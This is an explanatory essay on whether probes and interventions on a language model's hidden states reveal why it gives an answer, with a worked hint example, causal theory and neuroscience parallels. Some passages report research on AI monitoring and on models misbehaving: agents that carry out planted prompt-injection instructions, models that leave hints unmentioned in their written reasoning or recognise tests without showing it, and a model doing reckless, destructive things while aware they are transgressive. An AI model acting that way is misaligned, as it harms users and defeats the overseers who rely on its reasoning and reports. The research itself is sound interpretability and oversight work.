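# Whether probes and other readouts identify the cause of a language model's answer

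## How a language model produces an answer and how its internal states are read

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. In doing so it produces millions of intermediate numbers, which anyone who has the model's weights (the parameters set by training) can record. Much of interpretability research consists of reading these numbers. A readout is any procedure that turns some of them into a statement about the model, such as a label ("the prompt contains a hidden instruction"), a list of words, or a sentence in plain English. A readout can correctly describe what the numbers contain without showing why the model gave its answer, because the network may compute many things that never affect what it writes.

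People rely on readouts partly because the alternatives are getting weaker. An AI agent is usually monitored by a second AI model that reviews its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening. Apollo Research (2026), an outside evaluator, argues for access to model internals because a model may recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning. Linear probes, the simplest readouts, have begun to enter production use, as Jordan Taylor and colleagues at AISI noted in *Loss of Oversight* (2026), while more elaborate methods remain experimental. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic relied on interpretability analyses to find that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" when it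 does something reckless or destructive for a user. That finding is enough for an auditor who only wants a warning, but one who wants to know whether the awareness affected the action, and so what to change in training, needs a different kind of evidence.

### A question with a hint

Take a question with four options:

> Which planet has the shortest day? (A) Mars (B) Jupiter (C) Saturn (D) Neptune

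Jupiter is correct, with Saturn a little over half an hour behind. Suppose a model answers B, but switches to C when a user adds "I think the answer is C" at the end.

A researcher who can see the model's internal numbers before it outputs a letter might want to answer one of three questions. The first is which option the model is about to give, which is a forecast and need not involve the hint. The second is whether the hint had any effect on the answer's score, even one too small to change the letter. The third, which most people have in mind, is whether the model gave C because of the hint or would have given it anyway.

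Hints suit this kind of research because an experimenter can remove them and see what changes. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, and added a sentence such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is" followed by a wrong option. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with six types of hint. The share of answers that switched to the hinted option averaged 20.2% for the least susceptible model, MiniMax-M2.5, and 44.6% for the most susceptible, Qwen3.5-27B. So on most questions, the model processes the hint but does not switch to the hinted option.

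The model's own explanation helps less than one would hope. Among the runs in which a readout indicated that the hint had an influence, Hong and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 28.6% of the time, and Gemma 2 9B 23.1%. (Those percentages assume that the readout was right, which is the very thing in question here.)

### From the prompt to a score for every word

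The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The planet question with its hint is about forty tokens long. A token's place in the sequence is its token position, and the network carries one vector per position through a stack of layers that revise it. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, or activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so forty tokens produce about 5.2 million numbers.

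Current language models are nearly all transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture of them that most later work uses. Along each token position runs a single vector, the residual stream. A layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back in:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

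After ten layers, the state is the original token vector plus twenty such additions. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it, even if no later layer uses it.

The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of their (transformed) states, and adds the result to the stream. Attention can therefore carry information about the letter in "I think the answer is C" to the position where the model produces its answer. Because attention never draws on later positions, every hidden state before the hint in the planet question is the same in the plain run and the hinted run. Any effect of the hint has to pass through the states at the hint's own tokens and the positions after them.

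Only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next token. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last state at that position into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A model that writes out its reasoning first repeats it many times before producing the answer letter, and by then its reasoning is part of the input.

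### The answer score

Here are illustrative scores for the four letters, with the probabilities that softmax gives if one ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

| Option | Score, plain | Probability, plain | Score, with hint | Probability, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Mars) | 0.5 | 4.6% | 0.5 | 2.2% |
| B (Jupiter) | 3.1 | 61.5% | 2.9 | 24.0% |
| C (Saturn) | 2.4 | 30.5% | 4.0 | 72.2% |
| D (Neptune) | 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.2 | 1.6% |

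A single score means little by itself. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that logits have no absolute scale, so adding ten to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also leaves the differences between logits unchanged, which is why the answer score, or logit difference, is the score for one answer minus the score for a rival. For C against B, it is 2.4 − 3.1 = −0.7 in the plain run and 4.0 − 2.9 = +1.1 with the hint. The hint raised it by 1.8, changing its sign, and the answer flipped from B to C. The exponential of the difference is the ratio of the two probabilities, so C is about three times as likely as B in the hinted run (the exponential of +1.1 is about 3). With four options, the sign of C minus B settles the answer only if A and D both score below the higher of the two.

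This score is a simple function of the final state. Each letter has its own column of weights in the unembedding. Apart from a rescaling step, computing the score means subtracting B's column from C's, multiplying each number in the result by the matching number in the final state, and adding up the products.

### Linear probes

A linear probe performs the same kind of sum, on a state from any layer, with weights that come from outside the model. The researcher runs the model on a large set of prompts, say two thousand hinted questions, and saves one hidden state from each, always at the same layer and the same kind of position. Each saved state h gets a label, yes or no, for the property of interest. Then the researcher fits a list of weights w, one for every number in the state, and a single number b, so that the sign of

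z = w·h + b

matches the label as often as possible. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and summing. If a state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (0.8, 0.3, −1.0) with b = −0.4, then z would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.4, a weak yes. A further function, the sigmoid, squeezes z into a probability, here about 60%. Fitting means nudging w and b until these probabilities agree with the labels as well as they can. The model's own weights stay fixed all the while.

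A probe with 4,096 weights can fit its training examples by chance, so it has to be tested on prompts that were not used to fit it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to the states that a model passes through while it writes out its reasoning. States from the same piece of reasoning are very similar, so a probe fitted to some of them would easily score well on the rest. The paper therefore splits its data by question into five parts and scores each part with a probe fitted to the other four.

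Accuracy is a misleading measure here because only 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B carried the label yes, so a probe that always output no would be correct 83% of the time. The usual alternative is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen yes-case gets a higher z than a randomly chosen no-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

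Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the whole procedure at scale in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They studied agents that read emails, web pages and other outside material, in which an attacker may have planted an instruction. They saved the hidden state just before the agent began to write, and labelled it yes if the latest material contained a planted instruction. They fitted the probes on 8 combinations of attack, task and system instructions and tested them on 16 others in which all three were new. Across eight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes at the best layer reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, compared with 0.46 to 0.59 for random directions. The probe figures are slightly inflated because Dong and colleagues picked the best layer by its result on the test data, but this effect is far too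 small to explain the gap. The property is therefore decodable, meaning that one can predict it from the hidden state on unseen data. Further controls are needed to determine how much this result reflects the model rather than the probe or the data.

The labels determine what a probe is trained to predict. Dong and colleagues labelled each case by whether the agent had been exposed to the planted instruction, regardless of whether it obeyed. Hong and colleagues ran each question with and without the hint and labelled a case yes if the probability of the hinted option shifted by more than a set threshold. They fitted their probe to the state at the last token of the hint sentence. As a second indicator, which did not use a probe, they recorded whether the final answer changed. One could also label the same saved states with the letter the model eventually gave and fit a probe that predicts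 answers. All of these would be linear probes with the same formula, but a high score for one is no evidence about what another would have measured.

### Observing a run and intervening in it

A probe reads a saved copy of the model's hidden state. Saving the state doesn't change how the model computes its answer, and no part of the model uses w or b. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) names this disconnect as a main limitation of the method. A good probe shows that the states correlate with a property, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that property in its predictions. Dong and colleagues, for example, had a language model repeatedly rewrite planted instructions and kept versions that succeeded in hijacking the agent. On these attacks, their probe for the model Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.999. The hidden state clearly contained information that something was wrong, but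 the agent still carried out the attacker's instruction.

To find out whether a hidden state affects the answer, researchers have to change it. An intervention is a deliberate change to a hidden state during a run. The later layers then compute from the altered state, and the researcher compares the resulting answer score with the score from an unaltered run. Because the model computes the same scores when given the same prompt and weights, the change must have caused any difference between the two runs.

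Ferrando and colleagues list several choices for the replacement state: all zeros, an average over many prompts, a state from a run with noise added to the input, and a state from a run on a different prompt (the last is a form of patching). Zeros and noise can put the network in conditions that no ordinary prompt produces, and its behaviour may then be weak evidence about normal runs. A gentler option is to change the state along only one direction. In steering, the researcher does this by adding a multiple of some vector to the state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as a control technique that also serves as a causal test. If the vector is a probe's own w, the intervention changes only the part of the state that the probe reads.

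For the planet question, suppose a researcher has a probe that detects the hint from the state at its last token. If the researcher subtracts the part of that state that lies along w and lets the run continue, the answer score for C over B might fall from +1.1 to +0.3. The change to the state would clearly affect the score, but the model would still answer C.

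## Influence, answer and cause as three different targets of a readout

That intervention on the planet question changed the score but not the letter. A readout can accurately reflect a factor's effect on one of these without being informative about its effect on the other, so the targets need exact definitions.

The *answer* is the option the model gives or is about to give. When there are two options, the sign of the answer score indicates which one it is. A readout of the answer succeeds if it predicts the letter the model gives, whatever caused that answer.

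The *influence* of a factor is the change in the answer score when that factor changes and nothing else does:

influence of the hint = score with the hint − score without the hint

For the planet question, the influence was 1.8, enough to flip the answer. The same influence could also leave the answer unchanged, by raising a score from +0.4 to +2.2, where the answer is C either way, or from −3.0 to −1.2, where it is B either way.

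The hint is a *but-for cause* of the answer C if the model answers C with the hint and would have answered differently without it, all else being equal. Influence is a number, whereas but-for causation either holds or doesn't. The philosopher David Lewis once tried to define causation in terms of what he also called influence, where changes in one event alter whether, when or how another occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) records an objection in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain affected the fire, but most people would call it a cause of the delay and not of the fire. Similarly, a weak hint that raises a score from +0.4 to +0.7 causes the wider margin and not the answer.

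"Without the hint" also needs a definite meaning. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake made her ill if the alternative was leaving without it, but not if the alternative was paying for it, since she would still have eaten it. An experimenter can delete the hint, replace it with a neutral sentence, or change it to recommend D, and these changes may lead to different answers. A claim that the hint caused the answer must therefore specify the alternative. For the planet question, the alternative is the same prompt with the hint deleted.

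The hint is in the prompt, while a probe reads a hidden state. Showing that the hint changed the answer through that state requires establishing two links, from hint to state and from state to answer. The first is much easier to establish. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, showed why for brain recordings. If the experimenter sets the stimulus at random, any feature of the recording that varies with the stimulus must be an effect of it. No such rule covers the link from brain activity to the person's response, because the experimenter cannot set the response from outside. Similarly, any difference between a language model's hidden states in the plain and hinted runs is an effect of the hint, but this doesn't show that the difference affects the answer.

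### A model with three units

A toy network makes the definitions concrete. Let H be 1 if the prompt contains a hint for C and 0 if not. Let K be 1 if the model would choose C unaided and 0 if it would choose B. The network has three internal units:

a = H, b = K, c = H

The network answers C if a + b is at least 1, so its answer score for C over B can be a + b − 0.5. No part of it reads c.

| H | K | a, b, c | Score | Answer | Same run without the hint | Is the hint a but-for cause of C? |
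|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 | B | no hint to remove | – |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | +0.5 | C | no hint to remove | – |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | +0.5 | C | −0.5, answer B | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | +1.5 | C | +0.5, answer C | no |

The hint raises the score by 1 in both hinted cases, but it is a but-for cause only when K = 0.

A probe on c detects the hint perfectly, yet setting c to 0 doesn't change the score in any row. A probe on a works just as well, because a and c are equal in all four rows, and more saved states would not help to distinguish them. But setting a to 0 lowers the score by 1 in both hinted rows and changes the answer from C to B in one of them.

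Even the probe on a cannot distinguish runs where the hint was a but-for cause, since a is 1 in both hinted rows. A readout also needs information about K. The quantity a − b − 0.5 is positive only when H = 1 and K = 0, so a linear probe on both units could identify these runs. But a probe on spare copies of a and b could be just as accurate, identifying the cause correctly in every run even though the copies have no effect on the answer. That would be enough for an auditor who wants to know why the model said C, but not for an engineer who wants to edit the responsible state.

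### Observing a value and setting it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference between a and c. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases observed to have X = x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x from outside, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the standard example of a barometer. Air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, so a falling needle predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

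Unit c is the barometer here, since the hint causes both c and the answer. Suppose that H and K are independent and that each is 1 half the time. The model always answers C in runs with c = 1 and does so half the time in runs with c = 0, so c predicts the answer as well as the hint does. But if a researcher sets c, the model answers C in 75% of runs whether c is set to 0 or 1. For unit a, the model also answers C in 100% of runs with a = 1 and 50% of runs with a = 0, and these figures stay the same when a researcher sets a.

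To ask what would have happened without c, we keep the past as it was, including the hint, and change only c. An intervention on a hidden state makes this kind of change in the model itself, leaving the prompt as it was. We don't reason that if c had been 0, there would have been no hint, and therefore (when K = 0) the answer would not have been C. Lewis called this backtracking and ruled it out.

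The philosopher James Woodward lists four conditions that an intervention on X must meet to be a clean test of X's effect on Y. It must override everything that normally determines X, must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, must not result from something that affects Y by such a route, and must leave Y's other causes unchanged. Giving patients a pill in a drug trial can violate the second condition, because receiving treatment can help them recover even if the drug is useless. In the toy network, if an attempt to erase a also disturbed b, the score would fall for a reason unrelated to a.

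On Woodward's approach, a causal effect is the difference between two such settings with the background held fixed, and the hint's influence is a difference of this kind. In the toy network, this influence is the same for both values of K because the score is a sum. The hint's effect on the letter depends on K because a threshold comes after the sum.

Total influence can also be zero because opposing effects cancel. Suppose the hint raises C's score by 0.6 through one set of states and lowers it by 0.6 through another, perhaps states encoding that users are often wrong. Deleting the hint would then leave C's score unchanged, even though both routes affect it. Detecting either effect requires holding the other route fixed while varying the hint.

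### When two factors are each enough

The row with H = K = 1 is a case of overdetermination. The model would still answer C if either the hint or its own preference were removed. By the but-for test, neither caused the answer, which is odd because removing both would have changed it.

The best-known repair comes from Pearl and a fellow computer scientist, Joseph Halpern. It exists in three versions, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares. On all of them, X is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

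1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Some change to X would have removed the outcome, possibly with certain other variables held at chosen values.
3. No smaller part of X would have been enough.

The versions differ in which values the second condition allows for the other variables. The original and updated versions allow, within limits, values that those variables did not actually have. The modified version only allows holding variables fixed at their actual values.

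In Halpern's example, a forest burns after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough alone. The older versions allow us to suppose that there was no match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. The modified version does not allow that supposition, so only the pair counts as the cause, and the lightning and the match are each "part of a cause". The row H = K = 1 has the same structure, so the hint is a cause on the older versions and part of one on the modified version. Unit c is neither on any version, because no setting of the other units makes the answer depend on it.

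Andreas and Guenther (2022) base their account of causation on production rather than dependence. They set aside the information that the effect occurred, then ask whether the effect follows once the candidate cause is in place. A hint that is enough to produce answer C passes this test, regardless of what the model would have answered without it.

No theory of causation has won general agreement. Lewis thought that cases of overdetermination produce no clear judgements and so make poor tests of a theory. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition break a principle that he draws from the concepts themselves, and Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. For the hint, it matters little whether we use the word "cause". "The hint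 was enough, and so was the model's own preference" describes that row completely, and it is a better description than "the hint caused the answer" under any theory. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a similar standard for a model's written reasoning. Their requirements for a faithful explanation include completeness, meaning that it discloses every critical causal factor.

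An awkward feature of the modified version is that its result depends on which variables one lists. Halpern adds three variables to the forest fire example, for a fire started by lightning alone, by the match alone and by both together. If the first two are held at their actual value of 0 and the lightning is removed, there is no fire, so the lightning now counts as a full cause. Halpern considers this an advantage, since anyone who lists the mechanisms presumably cares which one operated. But in a network with millions of recordable numbers, two researchers could describe the same run at different levels of detail and reach different results, each correct by the definition.

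### When one factor shuts the other out

Pre-emption can look just like overdetermination from the outside. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which builds on Halpern's modified definition, describes pre-emption as a case where either of two routes might have been enough to produce the outcome, but only one operates because something prevents the other. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, yet everyone agrees that she broke it.

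The toy network becomes such a case if we change b to be 1 only when K = 1 and there is no hint, as if the model stopped working on a question once somebody had suggested an answer. With H = K = 1, a is 1, b is 0 and the score is +0.5. Deleting the hint changes a to 0 and b to 1, so the score is still +0.5. The hint is therefore not a but-for cause, and its total influence on the score is zero, even though the answer C came entirely through a with the hint present.

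Halpern's modified definition gives the expected result. Holding b at its actual value of 0 and removing the hint lowers the score to −0.5, so the hint is an actual cause. Holding variables at their actual values never makes the answer depend on K. In the rock case, we likewise hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle.

In this network, editing the prompt and intervening on a hidden state therefore give different results. Deleting the hint before the run switches b back on. Erasing a after the network has computed b leaves b at 0, and the answer changes to B. An intervention partway through a run keeps everything computed earlier at its actual value, which is close to what Halpern's test requires. If the network computes b after a, however, erasing a may switch b back on. Geneticists face the same problem when a backup gene becomes active only after they disable the main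 one. They solve it by first holding the backup inactive and then varying the main gene.

The but-for test can also count too many factors as causes. The model would not have answered C for Saturn if the prompt had not listed Saturn as option C, but someone investigating the hint is not looking for that explanation. The Stanford entry on counterfactual theories gives the example of a gardener and the Queen, who both fail to water someone's flowers. The flowers would have lived if either had watered them, but people blame only the gardener. A but-for claim is useful when someone already has a reason to ask about that factor.

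All of this assumes that the model outputs its highest-scoring letter. Many systems instead sample the letter from the model's probabilities. With the plain planet prompt, such a system would output C in 30.5% of draws, so a single C after the hint does not show that the hint was necessary. For chancy events, Lewis asked whether the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. Here, the probability of C would have been 30.5% without the hint instead of 72.2%. Fenton-Glynn (2016) extended the Halpern-Pearl definition to probabilistic cases. For work on the network itself, it is simpler to explain the score and treat sampling as a separate step.

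### The argument from a readout to a cause

Suppose that a probe detects the hint in the planet question and someone concludes that the model said C because of it. That conclusion needs five premises, where X is the presence of the hint:

1. The readout predicts X on new data.
2. It does so because the hidden state carries X, and not just something correlated with X.
3. Later layers read that same part of the state.
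4. In this run, the effect reaches the answer.
5. Without X, the answer would have been different.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (*Evaluating Explanations*, 2025) accept an explanation of a network as mechanistic only if it identifies a step-by-step causal chain, not just statistical correlations. By that standard, the first two premises are only preparatory, because they concern what one can learn from the state. The causal claims begin at premise 3.

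Comparing accuracy on unseen prompts with chance helps test premise 1. Testing premise 2 requires prompts that separate X from whatever usually accompanies it. For example, if every hint in the data is an extra sentence at the end, the probe may be detecting the extra sentence rather than the hint, so the test set should include prompts with an extra final sentence of the same length that recommends nothing.

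Weichwald and colleagues give two patterns in which a probe's weights mislead about which units the hint affects. In the first, one unit holds the hint plus an unrelated quantity n, and another holds n alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so it puts a large weight on a unit that contains no information about the hint. In the second pattern, the hint affects one unit, which affects another. The hint therefore affects the later unit too, but the probe can ignore that unit because it adds nothing to what the earlier one provides.

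The only direct test of premise 3 is to intervene on the part of the state that the probe reads, for example by erasing or patching it. Unit c satisfies the first two premises but fails this one.

Premise 4 is about a single run, but researchers usually report averages over many runs. In Halpern's example, the general claim "Smoking causes lung cancer" does not establish that "David's smoking gave him cancer last year." Similarly, an intervention that lowers C's score on average across a thousand questions shows that later layers tend to use the state. But some other route might cancel the effect on the planet question, so researchers have to intervene in that run.

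The evidence for premise 5 is a counterfactual run. When X is a hint, this requires no readout, because one can delete the sentence containing the hint and run the model again. Readouts are more valuable when X is something like the model's recognition that it is being tested, which may not come from any single sentence in the prompt and can't simply be deleted.

Premises 3 and 4 do not together imply premise 5, because the hint can change the state, and the state can change the answer, without the hint changing the answer. The philosopher Ned Hall gives an example. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder made him duck, and ducking allowed him to keep walking, but he would have kept walking if there had been no boulder. Similarly, in the toy network with H = K = 1, unit a satisfies premises 1 to 4 and fails premise 5. The pre-emption version also fails premise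 5, even though the hint did produce that answer. When the question is which route produced the answer, a failure of premise 5 therefore does not prove that the hint did nothing.

### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists had a version of this argument years before language model researchers did. They train linear classifiers on brain scans to tell, for example, which of two patterns a person is looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence of what those patterns represent.

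Their best evidence comes from V5/MT+, a brain area whose specialisation in visual motion was already well understood. Fewer than half the neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, are sensitive to motion, yet in one imaging study researchers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. A bias in the V1 signal, absent from V5/MT+, appears to explain the difference. Low accuracy can also mislead. In macaques, single-neuron recordings show that certain areas strongly represent face identity, but classifiers could not decode it from scans of the same areas.

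A reasonable defence of the dictum was that a downstream neuron can plausibly compute a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does, so the brain could seemingly read whatever the classifier can decode. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" and will use any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. The defence is stronger for a transformer, whose layers do take weighted sums of the residual stream. But the reply still holds, because the model's own weights determine which sums its layers take, and the probe's weights are fitted separately. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, claim more carefully that decoding can help show that information is present "in a format the decoder can exploit".

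de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace the mistake to the question of who receives the signal. In a thermostat, the current in the wire carries information about temperature because the heater responds to it. If the heater responded only to the timing of pulses, an engineer could measure the strength of the current very precisely and still miss the signal. They argue that neuroimaging often treats the experimenter as the receiver when the relevant receiver is the rest of the brain. In the toy network, the experimenter is the only receiver c has.

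Another proposed remedy was to check whether the decoded information predicts behaviour. In one shape-discrimination task, researchers could decode the shape's category from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly, but from the lateral occipital cortex only on correct trials. The lateral occipital cortex is therefore a better candidate for the area the person relied on. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as useful evidence but not as proof, because information in a region can correlate with what the brain uses without being used itself, just as unit c predicts the answer as well as unit a does.

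Silencing a region is a more direct test, but its results can be ambiguous too. Neurons in a monkey's lateral intraparietal area (LIP) accumulate evidence while the animal makes a perceptual judgement. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reports that earlier work had found no effect on decisions about motion when these neurons were silenced, which suggests that the signal was decodable but unnecessary. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, then inactivated LIP in one hemisphere of four monkeys. The animals' decisions became biased, but the bias faded while the neurons were still inactive, so something else was compensating. An experimenter who measured only after the bias had faded would have concluded that LIP played no part. A language model cannot relearn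 a task during a run, because its weights stay fixed, but its later layers may contain a backup route. A researcher has to look for one before taking an unchanged answer as proof that the erased state played no part in producing it.

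## What a probe's accuracy shows

Suppose a probe detects hints like the one in the planet question with an AUROC of 0.97 on prompts not used to fit it. This establishes premise 1, that the readout predicts the hint on new data, but not premise 2, that the probe succeeds because the hidden state carries the hint itself. With enough weights, the probe may have memorized the labels. The labels may also follow a simple feature of the text, such as its length, or the hinted prompts may share a layout that the others lack. Researchers have a control for each possibility, and each control has revealed problems with probes that looked convincing.

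### Learning the labels by rote

A token's vector identifies the token before any layer has processed it, so a large enough probe can learn almost any labelling, even a meaningless one, by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags for each word. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo's knowledge of grammar doesn't help with these tags, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

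| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the largest one does nearly as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

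The control has to match the shortcut available in the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the labels record whether patching a state into another run succeeds, which happens more often with states from early in the reasoning. A probe could therefore do well just by telling early states from late ones. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Probes for the real labels beat probes for the shuffled labels by an average AUROC of 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, so position alone cannot explain their success. For a hint probe, the most likely shortcut is the hint's wording, and a matching control would assign a random label to each wording.

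*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for posing a different sort of problem from the real task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag every time, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation. A control task also gave a misleading result in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). A method that probes a pretrained model by prompting it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The pretrained model could learn the random tags itself, so success on the control no longer measured the probe alone.

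Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the labels are to learn. Suppose two people have the same saved hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. If a shared probe gives the true label a probability p, sending that label takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1. The receiver starts without a fitted probe, so the sender transmits a small first block of labels uncompressed. Both people then fit the same probe to that block and use it to compress the next, larger block, refitting after each block until the receiver has all the labels. The message is short if the probe can learn the rule from a few examples, and longer if it has to memorise, because each new word's label then takes many bits when the word first appears.

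With a large probe on ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, a seemingly modest difference. But the message took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. A variant that directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights gave 85 and 470. A message that ignored the states would take about 5,100 kilobits. On the layer below, accuracy was higher for the random tags, but the real tags still had the shorter message.

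### When the text gives the label away

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, refit the probe and check that its score falls to chance. This can reveal overfitting and some pipeline errors, but not a shortcut in the text, because shuffling also breaks the link between the shortcut and the label. Detecting a shortcut requires comparing the probe with a classifier that doesn't use the model's internal states.

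*Represented but misread* (2026) tests whether hidden states carry information about a text's authorship. It compares its probes with four baselines, which use short sequences of characters, short sequences of words, 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and the average of the token vectors before the first layer. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will intervene or hold back. Before the model reasons, the probes only modestly outperform a classifier trained on the words of the prompt, so much of their early success could come from prompts that make the decision predictable. After the reasoning, they outperform it by a wide margin. But the model has written its reasoning down by then, and the classifier uses only the prompt, so a fair comparison needs a classifier that uses the reasoning as well.

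The way answers are labelled can also affect how probes compare with simpler predictors. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to write the conclusion of a logical argument and fitted probes to predict whether it was correct. With correctness judged by keyword overlap, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, reached an AUROC of 0.870 on new kinds of argument, compared with 0.856 for the probes. Two AI judges then relabelled the answers, which cut the share marked correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. With the new labels, the visible features reached 0.947 for a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 0.818 for the probes. These models usually failed by writing fragments, so most failures could be recognised from the text of the answer.

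Sometimes a probe may succeed by reading a different property that the state also carries. Many words belong almost exclusively to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammatical category may be reading word identity. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) test for this by predicting the hidden state from a list of known features, then dropping one feature and measuring how much worse the prediction gets. If dropping grammatical category made no difference while word identity stayed in the list, there would be no sign that the state encodes the category separately. In their experiments, grammatical and lexical features each improved the prediction even when the other was included. The method also puts features on a common scale, which probe accuracies don't. In a speech model, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but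 these figures don't show that the speaker affects the states more. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, their method is observational, so it can't show what the model does with a feature.

### Format and wording

Many probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, are trained to distinguish exam questions from ordinary user requests. These differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, with the two sets matched for length, and then rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe labelled 94.5% of these rewritten requests as tests, but almost none of those rewritten only to sound more academic, so it was responding to the layout.

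Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout, and the error on reformatted requests fell to 7.2%. Training on all four is the right remedy, but the result is less conclusive than it looks because every "ordinary use" prompt, reformatted or not, came from a single collection of user chats, and none of the test prompts did. The new probe may have learned what people in that collection tend to ask about.

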